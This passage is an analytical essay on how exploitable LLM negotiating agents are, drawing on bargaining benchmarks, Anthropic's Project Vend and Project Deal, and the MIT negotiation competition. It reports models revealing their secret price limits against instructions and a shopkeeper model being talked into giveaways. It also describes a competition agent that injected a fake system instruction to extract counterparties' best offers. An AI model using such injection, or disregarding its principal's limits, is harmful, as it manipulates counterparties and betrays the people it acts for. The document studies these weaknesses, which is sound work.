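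Suppose the bicycle seller, whose limit is $40, asks for $75 and always splits the difference with the buyer's opening bid *b*. The price is (75 + *b*)/2, so lowering the bid by a dollar lowers the price by 50 cents. A buyer who opens at $55 pays $65, and one who opens at $25 pays $50. Splitting the difference between the offers doesn't divide the gains equally in either sale. The seller gets $25 of the $60 surplus in the first and only $10 in the second.

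The seller's reservation price limits the loss. A bid of $5 leads to a price of exactly $40, and the seller should refuse anything lower. But at $40 the buyer already has the whole surplus, so this limit only rules out sales that are worse than no sale. It protects the seller better when the seller has a good alternative. For example, a seller with the neighbor's offer of $65 would turn down $50.

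Another protection is to match concessions, coming down a dollar only when the buyer goes up a dollar. If the buyer stays at $25, the seller stays at $75. A seller who instead halves the remaining gap each round, whatever the buyer does, goes from $75 to $50 and then to $37.50, which is already below the limit. But matching doesn't undo a low opening, because two sides that start at $75 and $25 and move at the same pace still meet at $50. To fix that, the seller can treat any bid below $40 as if it were $40 and start matching from there:

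| Buyer's opening bid | Price when the seller splits the difference | Price when the seller counts low bids as $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $55 | $65 | $65 |
| $25 | $50 | $57.50 |
| $5 | $40 | $57.50 |

The buyer then gains nothing by opening below $40, though a buyer who refuses to move at all can still prevent a deal.

### Limits that models reveal or ignore

A reservation price protects a model only if the model obeys it, and works best if the model keeps it secret. In the bargaining test in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled midway between the buyer's and seller's limits. Several small OpenAI models playing the seller often disclosed their limit early, against their instructions. A buyer who learns that the bicycle seller's limit is $40 knows to bid $5.

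Some models offer more than their budget allows. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had models buy products from real Amazon listings on a private budget. Llama 3.3 70B offered more than its budget in 15.6% of negotiations and Qwen3-30B in 10.4%, while GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, never did. In one transcript, Qwen3-30B had a budget of $56 and opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it raised its offer straight to $56, which left it no gain.

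The strongest recent models rarely accept a price beyond their limit. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each against a simulated counterparty. In 600 of each model's negotiations, no price could suit both sides. Twelve models never closed a deal in these cases, and the other closed one. A hard bargainer can still push such models close to their limits.

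### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) used simulated car sales to test whether a model that understands its counterparty well is harder to push around. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and color. Each had private weights for the importance of each term. In some sales, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each side's score is 0 for a deal no better than walking away and 1 for its best possible deal.

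| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better by 0.069 and the seller did worse by 0.044. The seller's drop could be due to chance, but the seller showed no sign of the gain expected from being better informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found something similar in their grocery sales, where the side that knew both limits got the smaller share.

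The sellers' written reasoning usually named the buyer's priorities correctly, but they used this knowledge to accommodate the buyer, often without asking for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. When sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior, the price was within about $1,000 of the price they got when the buyer gave way.

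The first price that either side proposed predicted the final price, while the weight each side put on price had little to do with it. We would expect this pattern from negotiators that split differences. Cosentino and colleagues didn't assign opening prices at random, so some of the link may have another cause, but their result suggests that an extreme opening may be enough for a hard bargainer, without special insight into a model's preferences.

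They also tried a remedy similar to matching concessions. Before each offer, both agents had to write down what they would give up and what they wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, this raised the share of deals that failed from 13% to 20% and made the agreements no more efficient. The individual proposals looked sensible, but the agents didn't follow them up over several rounds. A principal who wants a model to match concessions may therefore have to enforce the rule outside the model, for instance with a program that checks each new offer against the last one.

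### When the counterparty barely moves

Liu and colleagues varied the seller's character while keeping the products the same. The neutral seller had only the basic rules, the insulting one used threats and harsh language, and the unyielding one refused nearly every offer. They compared GPT-5.4 with a copy of Qwen3-30B that they had trained to maximize its share of the surplus. In the deals that went through, the buyers got these shares:

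| Seller | GPT-5.4 | Trained Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44% | 84% |
| Insulting | 14% | 50% |
| Unyielding | 2% | 13% |

GPT-5.4 looks like a fair negotiator against the neutral seller, where it gets slightly less than half, but it gets almost nothing against the unyielding seller. A near-equal split with an ordinary counterparty is therefore a poor guide to what a model will accept from a stubborn one.

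Softness can't explain the whole drop, because the trained buyer's share fell steeply too. If a seller hardly moves, a buyer can only get a deal by paying close to the seller's price. The shares leave out failed negotiations, so we can't tell from them how many sales the unyielding seller lost or whether being unyielding left it better off.

Insults already worked against earlier models in 2024, when *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* found that an agent could earn significantly more by insulting its opponent or pretending to be desperate. Pretending to be desperate appeals to sympathy, so it is closer to the friendly tactics in the next section.

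Zhang and colleagues found more reassuring results. Their simulated counterparties included a hardball type that applied pressure, and most models earned their lowest share against it. But across all types, counting failed deals as zero, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini took between 52% and 69% of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 got the most, and GPT-5.4 got 53%. These counterparties follow fixed formulas and don't look for a particular model's weaknesses, so they are a milder test than a person who has learned how the model bargains.

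### Measuring exploitability against equilibrium play

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, tests models in auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough for researchers to calculate the Nash equilibrium. It compares the models' results with that equilibrium and also pits the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, were vulnerable to pressure and to anchoring (being drawn toward the first number mentioned), and often produced inefficient outcomes.

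A model can depart from equilibrium without being hurt by it, as when both players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Exploitability depends on how the model does against an opponent who plays the best reply to its habits. Against the seller who always splits the difference, the buyer's best reply is to bid $5 and take the entire $60. Results against adversarial opponents are therefore better evidence of exploitability than distance from equilibrium.

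### Making a model more agreeable from the inside

In Noh and Chang's games, disagreeable personas took $67 or $59 of the $100 when they played agreeable ones, but a persona prompt partly tells the model how to play. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) changed the trait without such an instruction. They compared a model's activations on prompts that expressed a trait with those on contrasting prompts, then used the difference to push the model toward the trait while it played. The model, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters), played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against simple programs.

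Exploitability was the share of rounds in which the model cooperated with a program that always defected. Increasing agreeableness raised it by 0.44 from a median of 0, the largest increase for any trait. Retaliation, the share of a random opponent's defections that the model answered by defecting, fell by 0.75 from a median of 1. Forgiveness, meaning cooperation once the opponent had returned to cooperating, rose by 0.75 from a median of 0.

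Each player got one year in prison per round if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got five years and the defector went free. A player who always defects against the defecting program serves 30 years over ten rounds. Cooperating in 44% of rounds instead adds about 9 years to the player's sentence and takes about 13 off the opponent's.

Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years than a pair of unsteered models. When paired with a model steered toward another trait, an agreeable player tended to do worse than its partner.

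This experiment doesn't show that fair players get exploited, because Ong and colleagues compared a very soft player with a hard one. The hard player was the unsteered model, which always retaliated, never forgave and, in a version of the game with messages, lied about its next move in 70% of rounds. A fair player would probably behave more like tit-for-tat, which always retaliates but also forgives. Agreeableness hurt the model's results because it largely removed the retaliation.

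### Newer models choose whom to cooperate with

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5) a standard personality questionnaire. All three scored about 4.25 out of 5 on agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people. Each model then played 100 games of ten rounds against each of five programs, with and without its questionnaire scores in the prompt.

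Telling models their scores made them more cooperative. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the increase came against the program that always defected and the one that chose at random. This lowered their earnings, because neither program responds to the model's moves, so cooperating can't win cooperation in return. GPT-5 became more cooperative mainly toward programs that returned cooperation, and hardly changed toward the one that always defected. Without the scores, GPT-5 often cooperated until the last round and then defected.

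So newer models may be harder to exploit in this way, even though they score as agreeable on questionnaires as older ones. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the difference can't be due to long deliberation. But the comparison covers one company's models and one game, in which defectors are easy to tell from cooperators. In haggling, a hard bargainer may look like someone with little money.

The researchers also set individual traits to their extremes. With agreeableness at 1 out of 5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any program, including one that cooperated in every round. Always defecting against that program is the most exploitative play the game allows, which makes it hard to accept Sakai and colleagues' conclusion that the models showed no clearly exploitative behavior. They suggest that safety training may discourage such behavior, but if it does, changing one number in the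 prompt was enough to override it.

### Why retaliation limits the loss

The same game shows what retaliation does to a hard player's earnings. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds, two simple strategies would earn:

| Opponent | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
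| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |

Constant defection is very profitable against an opponent that never retaliates. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, less than half of what cooperation would have earned. Tit-for-tat needs no great skill or foresight, because it only repeats the opponent's last move.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos saw this happen when they paired four models in every combination for 50 rounds. Any two of the three larger models cooperated throughout, earning 150 points each. Llama 3 8B defected almost every time, and any larger model paired with it soon defected too. The results imply that the larger model cooperated in only about three of the 50 rounds, so Llama 3 8B earned roughly 60 points. That was slightly more than its partner earned, but far less than Llama 3 8B would have earned by cooperating.

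Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this effect contagious, but every game had just two players, so their study didn't show that defection spreads beyond the defector's partner. The game also used the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", and these models' cooperation largely depended on those labels. Still, models that cooperated with one another in every round did not let a defector exploit them for long.

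Retaliation is harder in a sale than in the prisoner's dilemma, where answering a defection with a defection raises one's own score in that round from 0 to 1. Someone who retaliates in a sale by refusing a bad price loses whatever the deal would still have been worth to them. If the buyer insists on $50 for the bicycle, the seller gives up $10 by refusing and the buyer loses $50. The buyer has more to lose, so a seller who is known to refuse such offers has a strong position. In a single sale to a stranger, though, the seller has no such reputation and may prefer to take the $10. Good results in repeated games therefore don't guarantee that a model will hold out in a one-off negotiation.

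### Hard bargaining also loses deals

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of each color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while the other colors have private values between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns proposing swaps, and each makes three proposals. The statistical agents estimate what the chips are worth to the other players, update the estimate after each response, and propose the swap with the highest expected gain for themselves.

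The people mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. The statistical agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused their offers. Yet groups of statistical agents achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, compared with 54% to 69% for groups of people or GPT-4o and 42% to 45% for groups of Gemini agents.

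GPT-4o was generous but still gained about as much as humans did, probably because it was trading with copies of itself that were generous in return. A hard bargainer wouldn't return the generosity, but Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so they could only infer that the models were open to exploitation. Their figures are also group totals, which show that demanding proposals need not destroy value, but not how much a demanding agent would take from a soft one.

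A rejected proposal in this game used up only one of nine turns, and it gave the statistical agents information about what the others would accept. These agents also accepted any swap that gained them something, however lopsided it was. People may refuse a lopsided swap if they feel insulted, even when they would gain from it.

Hard bargaining can earn a buyer more even in a single purchase, where a failed negotiation loses more. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the hard-bargaining buyer trained by Liu and colleagues closed 75% of the possible deals and took 41% of the surplus, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91% and took 18%. They report these same shares both for completed deals alone and as the average over all negotiations, which can't both be right because some negotiations failed. The trained buyer is ahead on either reading. If the shares cover only completed deals, counting the failures reduces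 them to about 31% and 17%, and the trained buyer's deal rate could have fallen to about 41% before it earned less than the GPT-5.4 buyer.

Early in training, the buyer learned to open so low that sellers kept walking away, and its earnings stalled. It then raised its opening bids, and lowered them again only once it had become better at keeping sellers talking. In the sale where the untrained model paid its full $56, the trained one opened at $10, went up to $25 and then $30, and bought at $30. The best approach against a counterparty that splits differences is to open low and then make visible concessions.

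Stubbornness alone did badly in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Besides the 13 models, they ran three simple programs that moved a fixed fraction of the way toward their own limit with every offer. The program that moved 30% of the way earned 39% of the surplus, while the one that moved 1% earned 27%. The stubborn program missed 8% of the possible deals and got worse terms in the deals it closed. The simulated counterparty's formula depends partly on how quickly the other side concedes, so the size of this penalty partly reflects the simulator's design. But every model from GPT-5.4 upward beat all three programs, which suggests that a negotiator gains more from judging when to concede than from hardly conceding.

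## Can a friendly counterparty exploit a model?

A buyer can also try to get the bicycle cheaply by being pleasant, which may seem safer than pushing hard because a pleasant buyer is less likely to lose the deal. Several different tactics count as friendly, and each relies on a different weakness in the seller.

A warm tone relies on reciprocity, the tendency to return kindness. The buyer thanks the seller, admires the bicycle and bids $45, hoping the compliments will earn a concession. An offer that looks generous works if the seller doesn't check the terms carefully. The buyer agrees to pay the full $95 but adds a line that makes the seller pay for any repairs. An appeal to need or fairness relies on the seller's eagerness to please. The buyer mentions being short of money this month, or a friend who paid less last week, and the seller lowers the price.

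None of these tactics depends on the seller favoring equal shares. A seller who aims for $70 because it divides the surplus equally has no reason to accept $60 in exchange for a compliment.

### Warm agents in the MIT competition

The largest body of evidence on tone comes from a competition run by MIT researchers. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent then negotiated with every other. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their prompts.

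In the final round, the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale involved only price. The other two negotiations covered several terms, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. The 2025 draft reports about 120,000 negotiations. The journal version has more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

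To measure personality, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and on dominance. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic and attentive to the other side's needs, and dominance meant being assertive, competitive and focused on one's own interests. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts as a check. The scores describe participants' instructions rather than the agents' behavior, but warmer prompts did produce warmer language. The correlation between an agent's warmth score and how often it expressed gratitude was 0.67.

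The researchers then estimated the effect of each trait while holding the other constant:

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | Higher | No clear effect |
| Own gain when there was a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Joint gain when there was a deal | No clear effect | Lower |
| Other side's satisfaction | Higher | No clear effect |

Warmer agents earned more in the negotiations over several terms when failed negotiations were included, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report the same advantage for the chair sale. These results resemble Noh and Chang's finding that agreeable personas got more deals on worse terms.

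Warm agents may gain less per deal partly because of which deals get counted. A cold agent fails to close many of the difficult negotiations and mostly completes the ones that go well for it. A warm agent also closes some of the difficult ones, where there may be little to gain. This would lower its average gain per deal even if its warmth never led it to make a concession.

### Does warmth exploit the other side?

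On average, warm agents did not exploit their counterparties. They took a smaller share of the surplus, and their counterparties got deals more often and did better in them.

Warmth increased the gains for both sides, mainly because fewer negotiations failed. In completed deals, warm agents did not create significantly more value than cold ones, so they don't seem to have been better at finding good trades.

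If warmth works by keeping the other side in the talks, it should help little when the other side has no good alternative to a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, makes this point in an interview for Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. He says a party with very poor alternatives may put up with cold or disrespectful treatment, while warmth can keep the talks going in a more balanced negotiation.

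A counterparty that is warm but firm in its demands is more worrying. One such agent in the competition was "Therapist 2.0". Its author instructed it to build rapport above everything else and to use what it learned from listening to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". MIT Sloan reports that it was good at closing deals, claiming value and creating value, and that it left its counterparties satisfied.

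Satisfaction is not evidence of an equal split, because negotiators may not know how much the other side would have conceded. A seller whose minimum is $40 may be delighted to get $50 from a charming buyer, unaware that the buyer would have paid $100 and that the seller got only $10 of the $60 surplus. The satisfaction ratings in the competition also came from the agents. In a separate part of the study, where people negotiated with the agents, the correlation between human and AI ratings was 0.54, so an agent's rating is only a moderately good guide to how a person would feel.

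A warm and firm counterparty could probably take most of the surplus from a model without the model rating the deal badly. It is unclear how often this happens. "Therapist 2.0" is a single example chosen by a press office. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so their study gives no evidence that combining the two brings more than the sum of their separate effects.

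Friendly words in a transcript are also a poor sign that a model is giving money away. In an example from AgenticPay, Liu and colleagues' set of simulated deals, Claude Opus 4 plays both the guest and the owner of a beachfront apartment. The guest introduces itself as respectful and admires the ocean view. The owner replies that this is the kind of guest it loves to host, and when it accepts the final offer, it says the guest has been a pleasure to negotiate with. Yet the guest raised its first offer by $50, from $700 to $750, while the owner lowered its own by $35, from $785 to $750. The owner's first offer was already a little below its listed rate, however.

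### Full price with a catch

AgenticPay also tests sellers with an offer that looks generous. A scripted buyer agrees to the seller's full asking price but writes extreme conditions into the contract. A seller that considers only the price would see this as the best possible offer.

In AgenticPay, the seller's gain is the price minus the seller's cost, plus or minus the value of every other term. If the bicycle sells for $95, the seller gains $55. Suppose the buyer adds a clause that requires the seller to pay them $1,000 if the bicycle breaks down within a year, and the chance of a breakdown is 10%. The clause costs the seller $100 on average, which turns the $55 gain into an expected loss of $45.

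Sellers run by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, consistently refused such contracts. Liu and colleagues call the test a small probe and do not report each model's acceptance rate. The refusals are reasonable evidence that these two models notice a blatant trap, but a moderate one may be harder to notice. A clause that costs the bicycle seller $20 would still take a third of the surplus, and a real seller would have to estimate that cost without help.

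A friendly counterparty may exploit a model more easily with ordinary terms than with extreme ones. In the car sales that Cosentino and colleagues simulated, sellers often gave buyers the warranty or interior they preferred without asking for anything in return. A buyer who pays a generous price and then requests several such favors may do better than one who inserts a single extreme clause.

A counterparty can also be generous first and exploit the model later. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the last round of Affonso's games, so a partner who cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth would often gain at its expense. With the payoffs in Sakai and colleagues' game, the partner would earn 32 points instead of 30, and Claude would earn 27. The loss is small because it occurs in a single round, but it would be much larger if the partner built trust in small deals and then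 cheated in a big one.

### Appeals to need

Liu and colleagues had buyers shop for real Amazon products, sometimes from a seller who begged. GPT-5.4 got about 38% of the surplus from the begging seller, compared with 44% from a neutral one. The buyer they had trained to maximize its share got 70% from the begging seller and 84% from the neutral one. Begging helped the seller, but far less than insults did.

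In a bicycle sale with a $60 surplus, a seller would have gained about $4 by begging GPT-5.4 and about $8 by begging the trained buyer. Insults would have gained the seller $18 and $20, respectively. The comparison is rough because sellers who begged and sellers who insulted the buyer may also have asked for different prices, so their words may explain only part of the difference.

Pretending to be desperate also worked against the older models tested in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*. Neither result shows whether the models conceded out of sympathy. A buyer may also raise its offer because it wrongly believes that a desperate seller can't accept less.

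### A shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the best-known case of friendly requests working on a model in real trade. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The system prompt told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees writing to it on Slack.

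The employees talked Claude into handing out many discount codes, and it then let many other people use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and the shop lost money. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claude praised the argument and later announced it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

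Generosity doesn't explain all the losses. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without doing any research. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. A generous but competent shopkeeper would have taken the offer, since the customer had volunteered the price.

Claude refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, even though it gave in on prices. This is another reason to treat refusal training separately from whatever makes a model a soft negotiator.

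Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it "far too willing to immediately accede to user requests". The setting fits that explanation, because the customers were the people typing to the model and nobody in the chat spoke for the shop. But Anthropic did not run the shop with a differently trained model, so, like the comparisons between companies' models, this does not test whether the training caused the behavior.

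### Refunds in place of discounts

In the second phase, described in the December installment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave the shopkeeper better tools, including a web browser, customer records and a display of what each item had cost. It also added a second agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

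After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. However, Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It denied more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many.

A refund costs a shop more than a discount. Suppose a shop sells $20 items and gives 100 discounts of $5 and 10 full refunds, which cost it $700 in total. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, it gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which also cost $700. Anthropic doesn't give the actual amounts, so we can't tell from the 80% figure alone whether the shop became less generous overall.

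The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive, Cash, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic gives more credit to procedures, especially a rule that the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Better prompts also reduced the unwise discounts. And the employees had grown tired of asking for deals, which may explain part of the improvement.

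Anthropic again blamed helpfulness training for many of the remaining problems, writing that the models made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This explanation is still a suspicion, but the second phase makes it a little more plausible. The newer models were more capable, had better information and were told to run a profitable business, but they still granted most requests for leniency.

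### Too fair or too trusting?

A model that gives away too much may be generous, or it may have believed something false. One way to tell is to ask what it would do if it knew the truth. A seller who knowingly accepts less from a buyer who is short of money is being generous, but a seller who does so because a rich buyer pretended to be poor has been fooled, and would presumably ask for the full price on learning the facts. The buyer who falsely claimed a limit of $80 for the bicycle exploited both the seller's trust and its fairness.

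Most of the discounts in Project Vend fit neither description very well. Employees didn't need to deceive Claude to get a discount code, and giving nearly every customer a code doesn't split anything equally between shop and buyer. Eagerness to please is the simpler explanation. The way discounts spread from one customer to the next comes closest to exploited fairness, since a shopkeeper who has given one person a lower price may think it unfair to refuse another. Anthropic doesn't report what arguments those customers used.

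In other episodes, Claude was simply gullible. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claude accepted this without evidence and, after a further suggestion, announced that an employee named Mihir was now the chief executive. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claude tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. That is well below California's minimum wage, so a strong sense of fairness probably didn't motivate the offer.

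Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop's setups from both phases, and they found creative ways to get free goods. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, covers the office and newsroom trials together. It puts the losses at more than $1,000 and attributes them to "social engineering", or manipulating someone into acting against their own interests. Because the reporters had set out to break the system, the newsroom trial shows what determined customers can achieve, but not what an ordinary friendly customer would get.

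In the MIT competition, the agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", also exploited gullibility. It sent its counterparties what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, with an assurance that the agent wouldn't see the answers. Whenever a counterparty then proposed something worse than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The question is mild, but the trick relies on the victim's readiness to follow instructions, so it could also work on a counterparty with no interest in fairness. The agent didn't come across as friendly either, since its satisfaction ratings were in the bottom 4%.

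Microsoft Research found that AI agents resisted obvious pressure tactics but fell for whimsical ones. It suggests this is because training texts reflect the tricks that work on people, and human raters and testers judge threats by human standards. A model could then be well prepared for a buyer's threats and still fall for a whimsical tactic that no person would take seriously. If so, a counterparty doesn't have to be especially friendly to exploit a model, and an unfamiliar approach may work better.

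### Separating tone from terms

The competition didn't isolate the effect of friendliness, which would require changing the tone while keeping the offers the same. Participants wrote whole prompts, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. The single warmth score also doesn't separate flattery from sympathy or gratitude, so it can't show which of them influences a model.

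An early version of AgenticPay came somewhat closer to testing this. It gave Claude Opus 4.5, as the seller, a friendly, professional or aggressive personality and paired each with the same three types of buyer. It scored the results out of 100, with higher scores for quick deals and for prices near the middle. With a busy buyer who tended to concede too early, the friendly seller scored 66, the professional one 55 and the aggressive one 44, so the friendly seller seems to have taken less advantage of this buyer than the others. With a buyer on a tight budget, the scores were much closer, at 90, 88 and 93 in the same order. But a personality prompt can change a seller's demands as well as its manner, and these results come from one model in a small number of sales.

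Experiments with people have also given mixed results on whether warmth helps a negotiator. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) cite one study in which a warm style led to worse results in haggling over a price, and another in which displays of positive emotion helped negotiators close deals and win concessions. They propose using AI agents to find out why. Researchers would vary warmth and dominance separately, in small steps on numerical scales, and pair every combination with every other. An agent could also start warm and turn dominant later. They caution that equal steps on such a scale may not produce equal changes in behavior, and that the same setting may work differently in different models.

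Even these agents might make softer offers when they use a softer tone. A stricter test would use scripted offers, with the buyer bidding $45, $50 and $55 for the bicycle in every negotiation. Only the messages around the bids would change, from neutral to complimentary or needy, so any difference in the model's prices would have to come from the wording. Some sellers could also be allowed to check the buyer's story, for example by looking at a bank balance. If the story turns out to be false, a gullible seller should stop giving discounts, while one that is merely eager to please would probably keep giving them.

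## What follows for using models as negotiators and traders?

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

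### Stronger and weaker agents in a real market

Anthropic ran three other markets alongside the real one, with the same people and items. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know which market was real or how the markets differed.

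For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so each gap is roughly an eighth of the price. The average participant took part in five or six deals in the real market, so using Haiku instead of Opus would have cost them about $14 over the week. Haiku users also closed about two fewer deals than Opus users. Anthropic warns that the price gaps may overstate the effect of haggling, because Opus agents may have been better at finding promising trades.

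One of the items was a broken folding bicycle, which an Opus agent sold for $65 and a Haiku agent sold to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic published part of a negotiation over it between two Opus agents. The buyer advertised that it had up to $100 to spend, the seller asked for about $75, the buyer bid $55, and the seller proposed splitting the difference at $65. So even the stronger model settled for the midpoint between the two offers and didn't use the limit the buyer had revealed.

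The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. These averages could hide unfair deals, since deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out. But the participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In ordinary life people would see only one result, so a bad deal would be even harder to spot.

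Aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Sellers who asked for a tough negotiator got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining difference of about $1 could be chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't save money. People chose their own instructions, so this wasn't a controlled test, and Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that prompting strategies affect results. Still, the result suggests that a principal may gain more by giving the agent a price than by telling it to be aggressive.

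The setting was also unusually friendly, because the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues. One told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Project Deal is therefore weak evidence about how either model would do against someone determined to exploit it. Haggling also wasn't the only risk, since one agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned.

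### When a stronger model isn't enough

Project Deal seems to show that people should use the strongest model they can get. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) supports this for avoiding bad contracts, but much less for winning a larger share of the profit. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will average 40 or 80 units. Liang and Xu explained the payoffs in the prompts and instructed both sides to refuse any deal that would lose them money.

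When copies of the same model played each other, the results by tier were:

| Model tier | Deals closed | Share of possible surplus realized | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Most of the loss-making contracts came from two older models that don't reason before they answer, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). In about four out of five cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

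That mistake is easy to make. Suppose demand averages 40 units and the buyer orders 40. It might calculate its revenue as 40 × $60 = $2,400. But demand will fall short of 40 about half the time, and demand above 40 brings no extra sales. With the spread in demand that Liang and Xu used, the buyer would sell about 36 units on average and take in about $2,160. A buyer that agreed to pay $2,300 would project a $100 profit, but on average it would lose $140.

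In Liang and Xu's tests, the stronger of two OpenAI models took more of the surplus. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. Between companies, capability was a poor predictor of a model's share. When each company's flagship sold to the other two, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 kept 43% and Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Liang and Xu didn't test Claude.

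All nine models also reached splits closer to even than theory predicts. In most of these games, profits shrank with every round of delay, at rates both sides knew. In theory, the more patient side, whose profits shrink more slowly, should get most of the surplus. When the seller was much more patient, theory gave the buyer about 13%, but buyers got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, theory gave it about 91%, but it got 71%. This looks like a fairness default, though the models may have misjudged how much patience is worth. Either way, the principal in the stronger position gets less than theory predicts.

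Liang and Xu doubt that a shared effect of post-training explains how the models divide the surplus, because the split differs by company. When the same model played both buyer and seller, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

### When everyone sends an agent

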